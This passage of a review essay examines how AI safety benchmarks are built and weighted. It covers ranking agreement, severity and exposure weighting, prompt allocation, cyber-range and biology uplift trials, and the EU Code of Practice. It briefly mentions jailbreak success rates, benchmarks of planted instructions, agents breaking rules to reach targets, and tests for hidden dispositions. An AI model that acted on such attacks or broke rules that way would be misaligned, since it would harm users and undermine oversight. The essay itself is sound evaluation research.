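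The review also compared how four of the benchmarks ranked the same 12 models. One tests harmful requests, two test planted instructions, and one tests whether agents break rules to reach a target. Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 for no overall agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10, with a *p*-value of 0.94.

This is even less agreement than it sounds. For *m* rankings, the average correlation between pairs of them is

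(*mW* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1)

Four unrelated rankings would give a *W* of about 0.25. A *W* of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended, if anything, to do slightly worse on the others. Given the *p*-value, chance could easily have produced this, so it isn't evidence that the benchmarks are really negatively correlated.

HarmBench and AIR-Bench ranked six chatbots in almost the same order, but a good score on one of the four agent benchmarks seems to predict very little about the score on another. This is a strong argument for testing different kinds of agent risk separately. However, the four benchmarks also differ in their scoring and the tools they provide, so the type of risk may not be the only reason their results differ.

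#### Categories from real incidents

Another way to extend a list is to start from harm that has already happened. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, built a list of risks to children from five expert guides and then searched two databases of AI incidents for anything the guides had missed. A keyword search found about 250 incidents. Of these, 90 were relevant, and most of those 90 fitted categories already in the guides.

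That could mean the experts had been thorough, but Kong offers another explanation, that reported incidents tend to be extreme cases. Slow harms are unlikely to produce an event that someone reports. An incident database may never include a child who gradually stops thinking through homework problems, or one whose family blames a change in mood on school.

The final list has six categories: education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy, and relationships with other people or with AI. Two of these, education and relationships, have no counterpart among AILuminate's hazards. Kong tested only education, using a language model to turn 13 incidents into 65 harmful prompts. Three versions of Llama Guard recognised 48% to 51% of them. They often missed requests for help with cheating, which their own categories don't include. The test is small, but it found a subject that a widely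 used list lacks.

Turning incidents into prompts also discarded information about what happened over time, which was part of what made the incidents useful. Twelve of the 65 prompts concern a lack of critical thinking. A request for a finished answer can be worded the same way whether it comes from a student who asks once and may be checking their work or from one who asks every night for a year and may be losing a skill. Kong cites other incident-based lists, on subjects such as privacy and synthetic speech, that involve the same choice between preserving what happened over time and producing prompts that a benchmark can use.

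#### Which gaps have closed?

The additions work best when testers also change what they examine:

| Harm | Nearest existing test | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by agents | Agent benchmarks | Good, though mostly in sandboxes |
| Harm spread over several steps | *ATBench*'s delayed risks | Some, and judges are still unreliable |
| Bias | Paired prompts | Good for the groups that testers choose |
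| Hidden dispositions | Six agent benchmarks | Some, but a clean result shows little |
| Dependence | Studies that follow users | Little, because benchmarks have no users |
| Effects on society | Research after release | Little before release |

Benchmark makers can't do much to test for the harms in the last two rows with prompts, but they could keep such harms on their lists and mark them as untested, as MLCommons did with six hazards in v0.5.

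## Should testing cover many harms or concentrate on catastrophic ones?

No tester can study every harm on a long list thoroughly, so someone has to decide how much effort each one gets. Most benchmark makers treat all categories alike, which is a value judgement even though it looks neutral. In AILuminate's pooled overall grade, an answer that helps someone make nerve gas counts against a system just as much as one that defames a singer.

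Any overall score of this kind is a weighted sum:

overall failure rate = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the failure rate in category *i*, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. Suppose one chatbot fails on 2% of weapons prompts and no defamation prompts, and another fails on 2% of defamation prompts and no weapons prompts. With equal weights, their scores are identical, though most people would rather release the second chatbot. AIR-Bench's main score is also an average refusal rate, with no weights for severity. A benchmark maker can avoid choosing weights only by publishing a separate score for each category and leaving the choice to readers.

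### How bad is a failure, and how often does it happen?

Few benchmark makers measure either the likelihood or the severity of a risk. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a company's usage policy. The other 22 rely on their makers' judgement or a language model's ratings, or give no reason.

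A benchmark also needs to state what the numbers on its severity scale mean. If it grades harm from 1 to 5 and averages the grades, a mass poisoning counts for at most five times as much as a rude remark. Yu and colleagues recommend learning from fields that already have justified scales, such as trauma medicine. For their own test of how chatbots respond to troubled teenagers, they asked experts to assign weights to four clinical levels of urgency, and the resulting weights were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

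To account for likelihood, they propose multiplying a benchmark result by how often real users make that kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from AIR-Bench and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last two columns show how many risky requests the model would answer per 1,000 queries of all kinds.

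| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1.2 | 9.0 |

Two of the published results don't follow from the formula. Violence comes to 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 1.5 in 1,000, and sexual content to 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 9 in 1,000. Each published figure is fairly close to the correct one for the other category, so the two may have been swapped. With the correct figures, sexual content is the most frequent problem, not violence. The general argument still holds, because the refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%, while the calibrated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800.

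The calibrated frequencies are still rough. The formula assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's, but AIR-Bench's prompts make the risky intention clear and many real users are vaguer. It also counts every request that the model doesn't refuse as a failure. Finally, it leaves out severity, so it can't show which category does more harm. On a platform with 3.6 million queries a year, the recalculated figures imply about 32,000 answers to sexual requests and 40 to requests about self-harm. Self-harm is the bigger problem if an answer about it does, on average, more than about 800 times as much damage as an answer to a sexual request.

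Yu and colleagues include severity in another example, which estimates a company's annual liability for copyright infringement. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that are jailbreak attempts (1%), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. This gives about $14,000 a year, or about $1.2 million if damages are near the top of the range, at $2.9 million. The benchmark result is the same in both cases, so a better copyright test would do little to narrow the estimate.

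Weighting a score by use can also change what it measures. In the test with teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each responded inadequately in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. But Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm is about 14 times as great, mainly because they assume that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the teenagers and Claude 3%. A health ministry deciding where to act first needs the weighted figure, while a parent choosing between the two chatbots needs the unweighted rate.

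### A rule for dividing prompts

Exposure and severity can also guide how many prompts each category gets. Let *e*ᵢ be the share of requests that fall in cell *i* and *s*ᵢ the harm done by one failure there. The expected harm per request is then

*H* = Σ *e*ᵢ*s*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Testers don't know the failure rates *p*ᵢ and estimate each one from *n*ᵢ independent prompts, so the variance of their estimate of *H* is

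Σ (*e*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)² *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) ÷ *n*ᵢ

For a fixed total number of prompts, this is smallest when

*n*ᵢ is proportional to *e*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ × √(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ))

Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. An invented example divides 1,000 prompts between a common, mild harm and a rare, terrible one:

| | Common harm | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Severity | 1 | 10,000 |
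| Guessed failure rate | 10% | 1% |
| Expected harm per request | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Exposure × severity × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) | 0.003 | 0.00995 |
| Prompts | 232 | 768 |

The two cells contribute equally to expected harm, but the rare one gets more than three times as many prompts. This is because an error of one percentage point in estimating its failure rate changes the total ten times as much as the same error in the common cell.

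These numbers depend heavily on the guess that the rare harm is 10,000 times as bad:

| Guessed severity of the rare harm | Prompts for the common harm | Prompts for the rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 968 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 751 | 249 |
| 10,000 | 232 | 768 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 971 |

Hardly anyone could justify choosing between severity weights of 1,000 and 100,000 for the rare harm, yet the first gives it a quarter of the prompts and the second nearly all of them. Exposure is just as much of a problem, because the rule multiplies it by severity and data on very rare requests are poor.

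Dividing prompts according to a wrong guess about severity can produce a less precise estimate of harm than dividing them equally. If the true severity is 10,000, assigning 500 prompts to each category makes the standard error of the estimated harm only about 13% larger than the best division. A tester who guessed 100 would have a standard error more than four times that of the best division. Equal numbers per category are therefore a reasonable hedge for people who can't agree on severity, provided they don't also give the categories equal weight in the score.

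The rule also needs a guess at the failure rates, although these matter less because of the square root. Guessing zero would be a serious mistake because the cell would get no prompts, so nobody would find out that the guess was wrong. Testers can avoid this by first trying a few prompts in every cell and using the results to divide the rest. Software can make similar adjustments while a test runs. For example, optstop, a tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

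Cost also changes the division. If each item in the rare cell costs 100 times as much as one in the common cell, perhaps because a specialist has to write and assess it, the rule cuts the ratio of rare-cell items to common-cell items by a factor of ten. The rare cell would still take about 97% of the money.

### Does the model give real help?

How severe a failure is depends partly on the model. Ineffective instructions for a cyberattack do less harm than effective ones, but a refusal rate counts both the same way. In this debate, depth means studying one harm with methods that measure such differences.

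SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own testing, GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share it didn't decline was therefore almost five times smaller, at 8.5% rather than 41%. Refusal rates don't measure how much useful help each successful attempt provides, however, and if that amount is now more than five times as large, the overall danger from these attempts has grown.

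Capability tests suggest that the help has improved a great deal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that models try to break into. The range imitates a well-defended company and has no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

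| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve runs are plenty for this purpose, because a model that succeeds less than 78% of the time has under a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

The result has several limits. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what members of the public can get the models to do. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other limits. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, although it had automated protection. The network was small and had no real users, and the models had a single narrow goal. A setup error also gave them a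 better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might achieve more with them than the models did alone.

The range measured what the models can do without safeguards, and the jailbreak tests measured how often the safeguards work. An estimate of risk needs both, because a model that can't break into anything poses little direct risk of this kind even if it never refuses, while a very capable one can be dangerous even if it refuses 99% of the time.

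Other capability tests grade tasks by difficulty. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones in one set of tasks, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the top "Elite" class, so that test can still measure further progress. AISI's range can't measure much more, except through lower times and costs.

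#### A trial with people

Testing a model alone is a poor way to assess harms that require hands-on skill. For these, researchers run uplift trials, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, reports the largest public uplift trial on laboratory skills relevant to making viruses.

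Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, both groups worked on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who was in which group.

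| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, people with access to the models reached the step more often than people without access. The models seem to have helped a little, and a large benefit on a typical task is unlikely.

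This is much less than the models' results on written biology tests would suggest, since leading models had outperformed experts on some of those. Novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong, and the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone.

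A refusal benchmark would have been little use here. Novices learning to grow cells ask many of the same questions as biology students, so a judge would have had no reason to flag the answers. If a model did answer an alarming question, the judge would have recorded a failure whether or not the answer helped anyone in the laboratory.

The trial's results aren't grounds for reassurance about current models. It used models that are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues say it isn't suitable for estimating the worst case. It was also too small, because so few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Yet it scheduled almost 24,000 hours of participants' time to study one route to one kind of harm.

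### The case for testing many harms

Frequent harms add up. In the recalculated table, Claude 3 Haiku would answer nine risky sexual requests in every 1,000 queries, and popular chatbots handle far more queries than the platform in the example. People are already experiencing ordinary harms such as bad advice and harassment, whereas estimates of catastrophic harm rest on guesses about exposure and severity. A developer that tested only for weapons and cyberattacks would miss the harms that affect most of the people its product hurts.

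Companies also have legal duties that don't depend on whether a harm is catastrophic. HarmBench, which focuses on catastrophic risks, has no prompts about regulated uses such as automated decisions about people. Evidence that a bank's chatbot can't provide information about nerve gas doesn't answer a discrimination complaint against the bank.

Perhaps the best argument for breadth is that anyone who concentrates on a few harms has to choose them in advance, and even specialists are often wrong about what models will do. Before the laboratory trial, a group of subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with language models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The actual figures were about 5% and 7%. AISI, by contrast, underestimated how well models would do on its cyber range. Its chief executive said that the institute had expected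 the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer, but the models solved it the first time AISI tested them.

If experts can misjudge the harms they have studied most closely, they can also overlook a harm entirely. Testing a few prompts in every category takes little effort and helps guard against such oversights, but only for harms that fall within the listed categories.

### The case for concentrating on a few

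The main argument for concentrating on catastrophic harms is that some losses are irreversible. When a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the user can appeal and the developer can correct the model before most other users encounter the problem, but nobody can undo an engineered epidemic. Developers can therefore learn about frequent harms partly from complaints and incident reports, but they have to learn about catastrophic ones before release. This is a reason to spend more on testing for catastrophes than expected harm alone would justify.

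Testing with prompt lists also lacks expertise. A crowdworker or a general-purpose judge can recognise that a response discusses a dangerous subject, but usually can't tell whether the instructions would work. Adding another thousand prompts of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of how often the model says something alarming, but wouldn't show whether it would help a determined person cause harm.

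Results from capability tests are also easier to act on. After AISI's tests, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. A two-point fall in an average refusal rate would be unlikely to have the same effect.

In-depth testing can mislead people too, because a thorough, expensive study draws attention to the harm it covers, and the lack of similar studies of other harms can look like a lack of danger. Capability tests also go out of date quickly, probably sooner than a list of prompts about defamation would. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier, weaker range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, two models had beaten AISI's hardest range in every completed run.

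The argument about irreversible losses also puts no obvious limit on how much testing should go to catastrophes. If testers rate a catastrophe as severe enough, the allocation rule assigns it almost every prompt, however unlikely the catastrophe is. This is one reason to treat catastrophic risks separately, with a maximum acceptable risk for each, instead of averaging them with other harms.

### How the EU and developers divide the work

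Recent rules for developers use both approaches. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the limited number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

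Companies that sign the code agree to list the risks their model could pose, taking into account past incidents and information from similar models, and to decide which of these are systemic. They must also assess a fixed list of risks, whatever their own search finds. An example framework from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the third draft of the code and has a similar structure. It covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation as known risks, and has a separate process for discovering others.

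For each risk that a company identifies, the code requires it to write scenarios for how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and keep monitoring after release. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable. A company therefore can't offset an unacceptable weapons risk with good results on manipulation, as it could if the code averaged results across risks.

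Between these full assessments, companies run lighter tests, which can be automated, at preset points. The results can lead them to increase the "breadth and/or depth" of the assessment. Using lighter tests to decide where to do fuller ones is sensible, but it works only if the lighter tests measure the right thing. For GPT-6 Astra, refusal rates would have been a bad trigger and short capability tests a better one, because the model's refusals improved while its ability to attack networks rose sharply.

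The code also calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, and for precaution where the data are too poor for a complete assessment. These principles are hard to combine for a rare catastrophe, because proportionality requires an estimate of the risk and precaution matters most when there is no good estimate. The code leaves companies considerable discretion, so it is important that they publish the severity and exposure they assumed.

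Developers' frameworks concentrate on fewer harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach this level.

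Ordinary harms appear in a different document, the usage policy. So a developer can have one list of everyday harms that it checks with prompts, and another of catastrophic harms that it studies with experts. This division is reasonable, but it neglects harms that are both common and serious. Yu and colleagues estimate that in about 100,000 conversations a month about self-injury without suicidal intent, ChatGPT responds to American teenagers with too little empathy or understanding. The estimate rests on assumed usage and doesn't count actual injuries. Still, a harm on that scale deserves clinical experts and studies of real users, even though it isn't a catastrophe by these frameworks' definition.

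Benchmark makers could combine the two approaches without settling how bad each harm is. They could assign 300 of AILuminate's 12,000 prompts to each of its 12 hazards, using 3,600 in total. If a hazard had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1%, assuming the prompts were independent and the judge made no mistakes. The makers could divide the other 8,400 prompts by exposure and severity, and publish how the division would change if their severity guesses were ten times higher or lower. Capability tests and uplift trials would need a separate budget, because no number of extra prompts can replace them. Their results should appear alongside the overall grade, not as part of it, so that safe responses about defamation can't make up for real help with a weapon.
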